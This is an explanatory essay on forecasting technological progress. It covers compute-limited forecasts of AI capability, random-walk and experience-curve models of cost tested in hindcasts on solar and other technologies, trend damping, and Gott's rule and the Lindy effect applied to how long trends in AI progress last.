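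Replacements keep arriving on time partly because engineers have more to gain financially from an alternative once the old technology has stopped improving. Another reason is that most products contain many parts, and one part can improve while another has stalled. Neither guarantees a successor. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so designers could run each new generation faster without overheating the chip. When that relation (Dennard scaling) broke down, clock speeds levelled off within a few years, after rising for several decades, and have never resumed their old growth. The number of transistors per chip went on doubling, and manufacturers used them to put several processors on one chip. A forecaster tracking only transistor counts would therefore have seen no change.

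New S-curves have kept growth going, but finding them has taken more and more research. Bloom and colleagues tested whether research productivity falls within each line of technology but stays constant overall because people keep inventing new lines, as when electricity followed steam and semiconductors followed both. They found that it fell 41-fold across the whole economy.

### Forecasts that depend on inputs

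The forecast "chip density will double every two years" is unconditional. Adding "if research effort keeps growing by 6.8% a year" makes it conditional on an input. The conditional version is more useful when people know something about the input that the trend line doesn't include, such as a company's budget or the number of factories under construction. It is also the only version that helps someone decide what the budget should be.

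*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts how METR's time horizon would grow if growth in compute slowed. Compute is the amount of calculation that developers use to train AI models and run experiments. In the paper's model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which improves according to the ideas equation, with experimental compute in place of researchers. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates. Given those constant rates, the model implies that if compute growth halves, horizon growth also halves after a delay of some months.

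They tested one link in this argument by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They call this evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, their model's forecast date for a one-month horizon at 50% success moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

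Since then, METR's doubling time has fallen from about seven months to 3.6 months, but the growth rate of training compute has not doubled to match. Either a given increase in compute now produces more capability than it did, or something besides compute is driving progress. A conditional forecast can therefore be wrong even when the forecaster predicts the input correctly.

### How long the inputs to AI can keep growing

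Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation updated in November 2026, and several of its other analyses give these growth rates:

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute for training the largest language models | 5× |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5× |
| Length of training runs | 1.4× |
| Power for the largest training runs | 2.1× |
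| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 2.5× |

Multiplying the yearly growth in spending by the yearly growth in performance per dollar gives a factor of 5.2, close to the measured growth in compute. About three quarters of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, comes from higher spending. If budgets stopped rising, better chips alone would multiply compute by only about 1.5 each year.

Growth in spending is the least certain to continue. Josh You estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the industry's because they have taken a larger share of the total. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. In one illustration from the article, the top two companies start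 with 20% of the world's AI compute and, if those relative growth rates continue, use about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the total, and the industry would have to more than double its investment every year for their compute to keep quadrupling.

Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 leads to $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of world output, and $64 trillion in 2033, roughly half. You concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy.

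Money doesn't seem to be constraining AI compute in the short run. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year, to over $40 billion. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and finds that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

Construction time might slow the growth of AI compute. Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. Investors who wait to see the returns from one stage before paying for the next will therefore wait longer each time. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would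 arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. There is little sign of the slowdown so far. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, whereas Edelman and Ho had assumed 2.2-fold growth for OpenAI. But they expect the longest delays at a scale that no company has reached.

Power is a smaller obstacle than many people expect. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report from September 2025, projects that the largest training runs will need about 10 gigawatts by 2030, an output that only the largest power stations reach. Developers can spread a run across several sites, and they can build off-grid gas generators or solar and battery installations. Epoch AI judges that power is unlikely to be a bottleneck before 2028 and that any shortage after that can probably be solved. It estimates that the world's AI data centres had a total capacity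 of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. A joint study by Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI found that more than 100 gigawatts is plausible by 2030.

The length of training runs has a clearer limit. A developer who trains for too long loses out to one who starts later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months and expects developers to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute drops from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times. *AI in 2030* cites reports that training times had settled at around two months, so this slowdown may already have begun.

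AI training data is an example of developers replacing an input that is running out. They could use up the public stock of human-written text around 2027, and they are turning to images, video and AI-generated text. It is uncertain whether these will fully substitute for human text.

The 2025 report concluded that training compute would probably keep growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030. The forecast matches the spending plans of AI developers and chipmakers until about 2028, and larger computing clusters were already under construction when the report came out. By the early 2030s, growth at that rate would require either investment on a scale no industry has ever attracted or a much faster-growing world economy.

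### When the technology does the research

AI might also remove the limit on the number of researchers. If AI systems do the research, better algorithms allow the same hardware to run more researchers, or better ones. In the simplest case S grows in proportion to A, and the ideas equation becomes

g = θ·A^(λ−β).

This is von Foerster's population equation again, with k equal to λ − β. If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next, and progress accelerates without any new hardware. If λ is smaller, each improvement helps less than the last, and progress slows down.

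Which of these applies to AI software is an empirical question, and other fields offer little guidance because the ratio of λ to β varies widely between them. It is about 5 for chip density, based on figures from Bloom and colleagues, but below 1 for the US economy, where research effort grew by 4.3% a year and productivity by much less. *AI in 2030* assumes no such feedback in its projections, but identifies it as a key way progress could be faster than these.

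The main objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as researchers, and experiments need compute. Whitfill and colleagues sketch a version of the equation that replaces S with S^α·E^(1−α), where E is experimental compute and α is the weight on researchers. If E is fixed, acceleration requires αλ to be larger than β. With λ at 1, β at 0.5 and α at 0.4, the feedback would accelerate progress if research depended only on researchers, but it fades when experiments are included. In an extreme version of the objection, researchers cannot substitute for compute at all, so a million extra AI researchers would not speed up progress without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues make this assumption in their main model, which therefore rules out acceleration from the start.

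In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson finds the objection unconvincing because more efficient algorithms let the same hardware run more experiments, and better researchers can choose experiments more carefully and learn more from each one. This is a good reply to the extreme version of the objection, since in most sciences careful experimental design does reduce the equipment needed. It is weaker against the moderate version, in which limited compute slows the feedback without stopping it. Davidson claims only a good chance that bottlenecks won't prevent an acceleration.

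In November 2026, METR found that AI assistance had probably accelerated progress at Anthropic, which is evidence that AI can add to research effort. The finding cannot settle the dispute about bottlenecks, because Anthropic's spending on compute was also growing about fourfold a year. A better test would be a developer whose compute had stopped growing while the AI systems doing its research kept improving.

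## Forecasting models tested on past technologies

A trend line gives one number for each future year. Someone choosing between solar panels and a gas plant also needs to know how far off that number could be, since an error of 10% and an error of a factor of five call for different decisions. To turn the line into a range of outcomes with probabilities, a forecaster has to model how a measure strays from its trend. Most of the research measures progress as a fall in the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of a product, because this allows comparisons between products as different as beer and transistors.

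### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

Suppose a product's price has fallen by 10% a year for decades, and a shortage of raw materials then pushes it 30% above its trend line. If the price always returns to the line within a year, the forecast for next year is a fall of about 31%, which combines a year's normal progress with the end of the shortage.

But the price may never return to the old line. In a random walk with drift, the logarithm of the price changes each year by a fixed average step, the drift, plus a random shock whose effect is permanent. The forecast is then a fall of 10% from the current price, and the best guess is that the price will stay 30% above the old line. This rule, which continues the past growth rate from the current value, is called the persistence forecast. Forecasters use it as a benchmark for more elaborate methods.

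If y is the natural logarithm of the price and μ is the average yearly step, the two models are:

- fixed line: y_t = y₀ + μt + e_t
- random walk with drift: y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

The deviation e_t affects only year t. The shock n_t affects every later year too, because each year starts from the last.

The models imply very different uncertainty. Suppose e and n both have a standard deviation of 0.15, or roughly 15%. A forecaster who knows the fixed line will typically be off by about 15%, whether forecasting one year ahead or twenty. In the random walk, the shocks accumulate but partly cancel, so the typical error grows with the square root of time. It is 0.15 after one year, 0.30 after four and 0.60 after sixteen, when the forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.8.

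The growth rate is also harder to estimate in a random walk. The average yearly change is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years, so the values in between don't affect it. With a fixed line, every year's value helps determine the slope. With 33 years of data and the same 15%, the standard error of the growth rate is about 0.3 percentage points for the fixed line and 2.6 for the random walk, so someone who wrongly assumes a fixed line will be far too confident in the estimate.

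Most cost series have only 15 or 20 yearly values, too few for standard statistical tests to tell the models apart. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) preferred the random walk because it forecast better on average, especially over short periods. The random walk is also plausible for technology because a factory that happens to find a cheaper process one year still has it the next. The fixed line may do better for shocks such as shortages, whose effects usually fade.

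### Where the error comes from

A random-walk forecast for h years ahead has two sources of error. The first is the future shocks. If each has variance K², then h of them together have variance hK². The other is the drift, which the forecaster has to estimate as the average of the last m yearly changes. That average has variance K²/m. Any error in it recurs in each of the h years, which multiplies the variance by h². Adding the two gives

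error variance = K²(h + h²/m).

The table shows the part in brackets for a forecaster with five yearly changes to work from and for one with 33.

| Years ahead (h) | Future shocks (h) | Drift error, m = 5 | Drift's share | Drift error, m = 33 | Drift's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 17% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 0.8 | 13% |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 67% | 3.0 | 23% |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 80% | 12.1 | 38% |

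With m = 5 and h = 10, the bracket is 10 + 20 = 30, so two thirds of the variance comes from error in estimating the drift, which is already present when the forecast is made. In general the drift's share is h/(h + m), which reaches one half when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover.

Suppose costs fall by about 10% a year and K is 0.10. A ten-year forecast based on five changes then has a standard deviation of 0.55, so the actual cost will be within a factor of 1.7 of the forecast about two-thirds of the time. With 33 changes, the factor is 1.4.

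These figures assume that the forecaster knows K. Five changes are too few to estimate K well, and Farmer and Lafond show that the poor estimate doubles the average squared error when they measure errors in units of the estimated K. It also makes extreme errors more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

### Thousands of forecasts from the past

In a hindcast, a researcher makes a forecast using only data up to some past date and compares it with what followed. Farmer and Lafond did this for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, milk and dozens of industrial chemicals.

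For a product with prices from 1960 to 1979, the first forecasts would start from 1965. They would use the drift estimated from the five yearly changes since 1960 and cover every year from 1966 to 1979. The next set would start from 1966, after dropping the oldest change and adding the newest. Repeating this each year yields 105 forecasts for a single product with twenty years of data. The whole collection yielded 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to twenty years.

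Forecasts from neighbouring years share most of their data, so the 6,391 forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests. To allow for this, the study simulated thousands of datasets of the same size in which the model was true, ran the same hindcasts on them, and compared the resulting errors with the real ones.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were too large. The average squared error was about twice what the basic model implied. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, a tendency for good years to follow good years and bad years to follow bad ones. They added a term for it:

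y_t − y_{t−1} = μ + v_t + θv_{t−1}.

A shock v now changes the logarithm of cost by v in the year it occurs and by a further θv the next year. Over long horizons, this multiplies the variance of the forecast errors by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). When θ is 0.63, this factor is 1.9, and the predicted errors match the actual ones at nearly every horizon.

They chose 0.63 because it produced this match. When they estimated θ for each technology separately and took a weighted average, they got only 0.25, which did not fit the errors. The higher value may therefore compensate for something the model leaves out, such as occasional changes in the growth rate. This hardly matters to a forecaster who wants realistic error bars, but it makes the fit weak evidence that the model describes how technology improves.

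Better evidence that growth rates are stable comes from varying the length of the data window. Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors kept shrinking as they lengthened the window from 4 yearly changes to 16, by about as much as they should if each technology had one constant drift. If growth rates changed often, forecasts based on only the last few years would have done best. At horizons beyond about eleven years, though, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Few of their series are long enough to test such horizons, so this could be chance.

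They also found that faster-improving technologies are more erratic. K is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. If autocorrelation is ignored, a ten-year forecast based on five changes has a typical error of a factor of 1.7 for a technology improving at a rate of 0.10 a year, and a factor of 9 for one improving at 0.50. These errors equal about five years of progress for the slower technology and a little over four years for the faster one, so forecasts of *when* a technology will reach a given cost are about equally uncertain for both.

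### The solar forecast and what happened next

Farmer and Lafond applied the model to solar modules, the panels without their installation. A watt of capacity had cost about $1,910 in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and cost $0.82 in 2013. Using 33 yearly changes, they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. With θ at 0.63, their formula gives these forecasts:

| Year | Median price per watt (2013 dollars) | 95% range |
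|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.41 | $0.13 to $1.30 |
| 2024 | $0.27 | $0.06 to $1.28 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

They estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Without the correction for autocorrelation, the estimate would have been about 1%.

Prices fell faster than the median forecast. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way et al., 2022) reports that solar costs dropped by 15% a year between 2010 and 2020. That figure covers whole solar systems and includes three years before the forecast began, so the comparison is rough. If module prices had fallen at the same rate from 2013, they would have reached about 26 cents a watt in 2020, well inside the forecast range. In 2024, Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for around 10 cents a watt, or 7 to 8 cents in 2013 dollars, which was about half the median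 forecast for 2030. Under the model, a price that low by 2024 had roughly a one in twenty chance.

One result near the edge of a range does not show that the range was wrong, especially since solar is famous partly because its price fell so much. Some of the fall may also be temporary, because the 2024 price came during a glut in which many manufacturers lost money, and a price below cost can't last. The random walk makes no distinction between a glut and a lasting technical improvement, so its next forecast would assume the whole fall is permanent.

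The same thing had happened in reverse a few years earlier. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues fitted a fixed trend line to the cost of solar electricity from 1977 to 2009. Expensive materials had recently pushed costs above the line, so their forecast began with a sharp drop. A random walk forecast would have started from the high price and fallen only at the normal rate. The unusually fast fall in solar costs after 2010 looks partly like the return to trend that the fixed line predicted, so the random walk, which does better across 53 technologies, was probably the worse model for solar in 2009.

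### Does it help to know how much factories will produce?

Moore's law forecasts cost from the date alone, while Wright's law requires cumulative production. In principle, that extra information should improve the forecast.

Nagy and colleagues tested this on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of cost and production data. They compared six formulas: Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, a formula based on yearly production alone (which would capture economies of scale but not experience), and two combinations. For each possible starting year, they fitted every formula to the earlier data and forecast the remaining years.

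Wright's law produced the best forecasts. Moore's law was nearly as accurate, though the gap grew slightly at long horizons. Yearly production alone did worse at short horizons, which suggests that accumulated experience has some predictive value of its own. A formula combining Moore's and Wright's laws fit past data well but forecast so poorly that it was dropped from the comparison. When cost, time and production all follow smooth trends, a short data series isn't enough to separate the effects of time and production, and the extra constant ends up fitting noise.

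Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of about a factor of five. Using Wright's law instead of Moore's would have changed both forecasts only slightly.

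Nagy and colleagues compared Moore's law and Wright's law using fixed trend lines. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* repeated the comparison on 51 of Farmer and Lafond's technologies, using a model in which random shocks accumulate. The two laws had nearly the same forecast errors. When Moore's law overestimated a product's progress, Wright's law usually did too, by a similar amount. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate.

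Even this small advantage overstates how well Wright's law would forecast costs for a given date, because both tests used the actual figures for later production. Someone forecasting in 1970 would have had to guess how much factories would produce by 1980. The tests do show how well Wright's law predicts cost from production, which is useful for someone who controls production.

Any advantage of Wright's law was also hard to detect in these data, because production mostly grew at a steady rate, and the two laws make the same predictions when it does. More uneven production would also have allowed a better estimate of how strongly costs respond to experience. Very few products in these collections had long declines in production, so the near tie is good evidence about periods of steady growth but little evidence about what happens when an industry stops growing.

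A government that wants to push costs down by expanding production faces the opposite case. If cumulative production has grown at a steady rate r and will grow at a new rate r′, the error variance for Wright's law becomes

K²(h + (h²/m)·(r′/r)²).

Doubling the growth of production makes the second term four times as large. For a ten-year forecast based on 33 changes, this raises the bracket from 13 to 22 and the typical error by 30%. The forecast becomes less reliable the further the plan departs from past experience. The 30% increase doesn't include the added uncertainty about whether production causes costs to fall.

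### From solar panels to a whole energy system

Way and colleagues used the random-walk version of Wright's law to estimate what it would cost to replace fossil fuels. They applied it to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. Hindcasts for the first three were reasonable, with most later costs inside the 95% ranges. Forecasts for electrolysers, which had a short and volatile record, were less accurate, but the ranges were wide enough to reflect this.

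The forecasts for oil, coal and gas use a different model, in which prices drift back towards a long-run average. Fossil fuel prices behave roughly like a random walk for about a decade, but over longer periods they tend to return to earlier levels. Adjusted for inflation, they are close to their level of 140 years ago. A random walk model would have produced price ranges for 2050 that are implausible given a century of price history.

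They then wrote three scenarios for how quickly the world adopts each technology and simulated many possible cost paths for each. In the fastest scenario, which largely phased out fossil fuels in about twenty years, solar electricity had a 95% chance of costing between $2 and $40 per megawatt-hour in 2050. This scenario was cheaper than staying with fossil fuels in about 80% of the simulations, and its expected saving was $5 trillion to $15 trillion.

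The 80% is the chance that a fast transition would save money if the world carried one out. The model does not estimate how likely the world is to do so. The simulations also follow the scenario whatever happens to costs. If batteries turned out expensive, a real energy system would use fewer of them, but the simulated one does not, which makes the bad outcomes look worse than they would be. Costs that the model omits or tracks only roughly, such as expanding the electricity grid, could instead make the transition look cheaper than it would be, although Way and colleagues say that they chose pessimistic assumptions for clean technologies throughout.

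Later work has begun to forecast production instead of assuming it. For *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) collected adoption histories for 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their S-curves have very similar shapes. In hindcasts, the central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the actual level, even when made decades ahead, at a point when a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual adoption.

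A factor-of-two error in cumulative production is tolerable when forecasting costs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* estimates how the cost of solar modules responds to experience. With that estimate, halving cumulative production raises the forecast cost by about 30%, much less than the uncertainty from cost shocks over a decade or more. But future solar output is less certain than the typical hindcast error suggests. Wagenvoort and colleagues forecast with 90% probability that solar will supply between 18,000 and 290,000 terawatt-hours in 2050. If cumulative production were uncertain by the same factor of 16, that alone would make the cost forecast vary almost threefold.

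Starting at 5% of eventual adoption also relies on some hindsight, because nobody can tell at the time whether a technology has reached 5% or 50%. All 120 histories are of technologies that reached maturity, so a product that stalled after a promising start would be missing.

### Which technologies get into the data

The cost studies have a similar problem. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and maize. This makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but they judged improvement on the whole record, including the years they would later forecast. A product that got cheaper for eight years and then more expensive for eight would probably fail that test, and a persistence forecast made in its eighth year would have been badly wrong. Removing such products makes the method look more accurate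 than it would have been for anyone using it at the time.

The selection starts earlier, because researchers took the series from published studies of learning and experience. People tend to publish experience curves for products that got cheaper, and products that left the market early may have no cost record at all. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* says that its sample is probably strongly biased. Way and colleagues estimate that the vast majority of technologies do not get cheaper after inflation, but 80% of those in Farmer and Lafond's original collection did.

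Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 technologies. Many of their data series end around 1970 because they come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. The 1973 oil shock raised the price of the raw material for many of these products, so a few more years of data would have tested the forecasts against the sort of break in trend that worries sceptics.

Some of the data problems have the opposite effect. The series count a 1950 television and a 1970 television as the same unit even though the later one was much better, and some record prices when the researchers wanted costs. Farmer and Lafond argue that cleaner data would make the forecasts more accurate. They are probably right about measurement noise, but cleaner measurements would not add the failed technologies that are missing from the data. The error ranges are most trustworthy for a technology with a long record of getting cheaper,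 like solar in 2013, and least trustworthy for a new product with five good years behind it.

### Whether to damp the trend

Forecasters of sales and other business figures often assume that a trend will fade. In a damped trend, each future year adds only a fraction φ of the previous year's step. The total change after h years is

μ(φ + φ² + … + φ^h),

which can never exceed μφ/(1 − φ). With φ at 0.9, ten years bring only 5.9 years' worth of progress at the old rate, and all of future time brings nine.

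The evidence for damping trends in business forecasting is strong. Damped trends have repeatedly beaten undamped ones in the forecasting competitions that Spyros Makridakis has organised since the early 1980s, the fourth of which, in 2018, used 100,000 time series. J. Scott Armstrong, who spent decades reviewing experiments on forecasting methods, advised forecasters to be conservative and to damp trends more heavily the less certain they are.

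Part of the explanation also applies to technology. A trend estimated from a few years of data partly reflects luck, and the technologies that grew fastest in those years are likely to have had the most luck. In the m = 5 hindcasts, errors in the estimated drift cause most of the error in ten-year forecasts. Technology forecasts may also need more damping than those in the competitions, because the competitions' standard method extends a straight line, whose percentage growth already falls as the level rises, while a technology forecaster usually extends an exponential, whose percentage growth stays constant.

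However, damping pulls every forecast towards no change. That is a sensible default for breakfast cereal sales, which may rise for two years and then fall. For computer memory, which has become cheaper for decades, the typical rate of progress among similar technologies is a better default. A forecaster with little data can average the product's own rate with that typical rate, and one with a longer record can use more of the record. Estimating the trend from 16 yearly changes instead of 5 cuts the theoretical variance of a ten-year forecast from 30K² to about 16K² without assuming that progress will fade.

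The competitions also used shorter horizons, at most six years for yearly series and much less for monthly ones. Their results therefore cannot show whether damping improves a twenty-year forecast, where it makes the largest difference.

The evidence from technology is mixed on whether forecasts should damp trends. If trends usually faded, forecasts that assume they persist would be too optimistic on average, but Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias of this kind up to eleven years ahead. The slower progress beyond that would support mild damping of long forecasts, and the failures missing from their data suggest that the true bias is larger than they measured. Philippon's additive model of productivity also supports only mild damping, since the percentage growth rate took forty years to halve. Too much damping would have made forecasts of solar prices too pessimistic. With φ at 0.9,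 a forecast from 2013 would have put the 2024 module price at 44 cents, about six times the actual price, and would have ruled out any price below 33 cents forever.

For a technology with decades of steady progress, the evidence therefore favours little or no damping over the first ten years and some after that. Forecasts based on a short record should be more cautious. How much more depends on how many comparable technologies stalled, which is hard to measure with the existing collections.

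### Beyond the cost of energy

*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this research at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. The method is still largely the one from 2015. It treats technologies as random processes of the same form, with different rates and volatilities, and pools their forecast errors. Lafond lists work in progress that includes renewable energy cost forecasts for individual countries. Way and colleagues' model uses global averages, which hide large differences between countries.

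The group also plans to study artificial intelligence. INET Oxford describes a research programme that will examine how quickly AI tools spread and how their capabilities improve, alongside the energy transition, and will publish its data through Our World in Data. The existing methods should work reasonably well for adoption, since researchers can count users as they once counted telephones. Capability is harder to forecast because AI has few measures with a constant unit. Researchers could pool thousands of cost forecasts because units such as the kilowatt-hour stayed the same from 1980 to 2020. The records for AI are also so short that a forecaster has little more to work with than the five yearly changes used in the hindcasts.

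## How long an existing trend is likely to last

The random-walk model assumes that a technology's average growth rate stays the same. A forecaster who doubts this also needs to estimate the chance that the rate will change before the forecast date. When a technology is new and the causes of its growth are unclear, the trend's age may be the only evidence of how long it will last.

### Gott's rule

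In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and estimated how long it would stand. Gott had no reason to think that the visit came at a special time in the Wall's life, so there was a 50% chance that it came in the middle half. The Wall's future would be three times as long as its past at the start of that half, and a third as long at the end. The Wall therefore had a 50% chance of lasting between 2.7 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. Ord (2023) recounts in *The Lindy Effect* that this prompted Gott to publish the method in *Nature*, as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993).

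To apply this to a trend, suppose it has lasted T years so far and will last L years in total. If a forecaster comes across it at a random moment, the fraction of its life that is over, T/L, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least Y more years if L is at least T + Y, which is the same as T/L being at most T/(T + Y). The chance of that is

P(at least Y more years) = T/(T + Y).

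A trend's median remaining life equals its current age. A ten-year-old trend has a 91% chance of lasting another year, a 50% chance of lasting another ten, and a 9% chance of lasting another hundred.

### The Lindy effect and Laplace's rule

The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer futures. Ord shows that it can arise even if nothing gets sturdier with age. Suppose half of all trends have a 50% chance of ending each year, the other half have a 5% chance, and a forecaster can't tell which are which. A new trend has about a 28% chance of ending in its first year. After five years, 96% of the surviving trends are the more durable kind, and a survivor has about a 7% chance of ending in the next year.

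The effect has two exact versions, which Ord points out are incompatible. If the median remaining life always equals the current age T, the chance of lasting at least Y more years is T/(T + Y), as in Gott's rule. If the average remaining life always equals the age, the chance is the square of that, (T/(T + Y))².

Gott's formula also follows from Laplace's rule of succession, which forecasters use for events that have rarely or never happened. After N trials without an event, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/(N + 2) that the event happens in the next trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, show that the answer depends on what counts as a trial. If a region has had no earthquake for a decade, the chance of another decade without one is 67% if a trial is a decade, but 52% if a trial is a year. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50%, and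 the general formula becomes T/(T + Y). If the event has happened n times in the T years, their version gives

P(no event in the next Y years) = (T/(T + Y))^(n+1).

The agreement between Laplace and Gott is not independent confirmation, because both derivations start from ignorance about how long such things usually last.

### Alexander's argument about AI

In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander used the rule to answer a common claim about AI, that progress must soon level off because every exponential eventually turns into an S-curve. Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that every exponential ends, but points out that forecasters often expect the end too early. Forecasters repeatedly predicted that new solar installations would level off, but installations kept growing. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's time horizons and predicted a slowdown, but the next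 AI model soon exceeded their forecast. Alexander picked these examples because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often predictions of a slowdown are wrong.

Alexander says that the best forecasts come from understanding what drives a trend, and that someone who doesn't understand it should fall back on its age. If the current era of AI progress began in 2019, it is seven years old. Judged by age alone, it has a 50% chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two. Anyone who expects it to end earlier should explain why.

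The 22% comes from the median version of the Lindy effect, although Alexander first describes the rule using averages. The average version gives the trend a 40% chance of ending within two years and a median remaining life of 2.9 years. Seven years of data on one trend can't show which version is right, and Alexander admits not knowing what the assumed distribution would mean for AI.

The rule also gives the chance that a trend will change, but not the direction of the change. Alexander's 22% chance of a change within two years includes the possibility that AI progress speeds up, so on these assumptions the chance that it levels off in that time is less than 22%. Someone who predicts that progress is about to accelerate also needs a reason beyond the fact that trends end.

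The argument is therefore a good reply to someone who is sure that AI progress will level off in the next year or two but cannot explain why. It does little to rebut a forecast of a slowdown in the 2030s, since the rule gives even odds of some change by 2033.

### When did the trend start?

To use the rule, a forecaster has to know when the trend began, which is unclear if its growth rate changed along the way. Suppose a measure has grown exponentially for eight years, but its growth rate rose two and a half years ago. There are at least three ways to calculate the chance of two more years:

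| How the forecaster counts | Calculation | Chance of two more years | Median remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trend, eight years old | 8/10 | 80% | 8 years |
| A new trend, two and a half years old | 2.5/4.5 | 56% | 2.5 years |
| Eight years with one change of rate | (8/10)² | 64% | 3.3 years |

The first row gives the chance that the measure will keep growing exponentially, whether or not its rate changes, while the other two give the chance that it will keep growing at its *current* rate. A forecaster could consistently believe both 80% and 56%, which would leave a 24% chance that exponential growth continues at a different rate.

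For the current rate, 64% is usually the better estimate. The 56% estimate leaves out the five and a half years before the change, when the growth rate was steady, and those years are evidence that changes are infrequent. Sevilla and Erdil's formula uses the whole period, but it assumes that changes occur independently at a constant underlying rate. If one change makes another more likely, as when a technology is new and its growth rate hasn't yet stabilized, the earlier years are less relevant and the estimate should be lower.

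Alexander's starting date of 2019 suits the question of whether AI will keep improving rapidly. It is less suitable for forecasting when AI will reach a particular time horizon, because the doubling time METR measures has roughly halved since then.

The choice of measure can shift a trend's starting date by decades. When Moore made his prediction in 1965, integrated circuits were about six years old, so Gott's rule would have given their progress an 11% chance of lasting another fifty years. Calculating machines in general had been improving for about fifty years by then, and starting from that date raises the chance to 50%. Chip density kept growing exponentially for another half-century, although its doubling time lengthened from one year to about two in the 1970s.

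In *Against the Copernicans*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson (2007) showed that the rule leads to a contradiction when two things have different starting dates. His example was a pair of plays, but the argument also applies to two unrelated trends, one eight years old and the other two and a half. The rule gives the younger trend a 56% chance of lasting two more years. The two trends have been running together for two and a half years, so the rule also gives a 56% chance that both will last two more years. If both figures are right, the older trend is certain to last whenever the younger one does, which is absurd for unrelated trends.

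Some commenters on Weatherson's post replied that the rule applies only when nothing else is known, and that knowing an event has two parts breaks this condition. They are right, and the sensible calculation is to apply the rule to each trend and multiply the probabilities, which gives 44% if the trends are independent. But this condition severely limits the rule, because most technology trends have several parts. If AI progress requires growth in both spending and chip production, a forecaster will get different answers from the age of AI progress and the ages of its inputs.

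### Does knowing the age help?

The physicist Carlton Caves raises a more basic objection in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). He argues that Gott's derivation stops working once the forecaster knows the trend's age. Suppose every trend lasts exactly ten years. A forecaster who arrives at a random moment has a 50% chance of arriving in the first half of a trend's life. But if the trend turns out to be eight years old, it has exactly two years left, while Gott's rule gives it a 50% chance of lasting at least eight more.

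Once a trend's age is known, the forecast depends on how long trends of that kind usually last. Caves shows that Gott's rule is correct if the frequency of a total lifetime L is proportional to 1/L². Under that distribution, half of the trends that reach ten years also reach twenty, and half of those reach forty. The distribution has no typical lifetime and looks the same whether time is measured in weeks or centuries.

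To make the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department in 1999. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and all six dogs had died by 2008. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), Gott replies that the rule applies to a dog chosen at random and that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition. That is a fair defence of the derivation, but it doesn't help a forecaster, who always has a particular trend of known age in mind.

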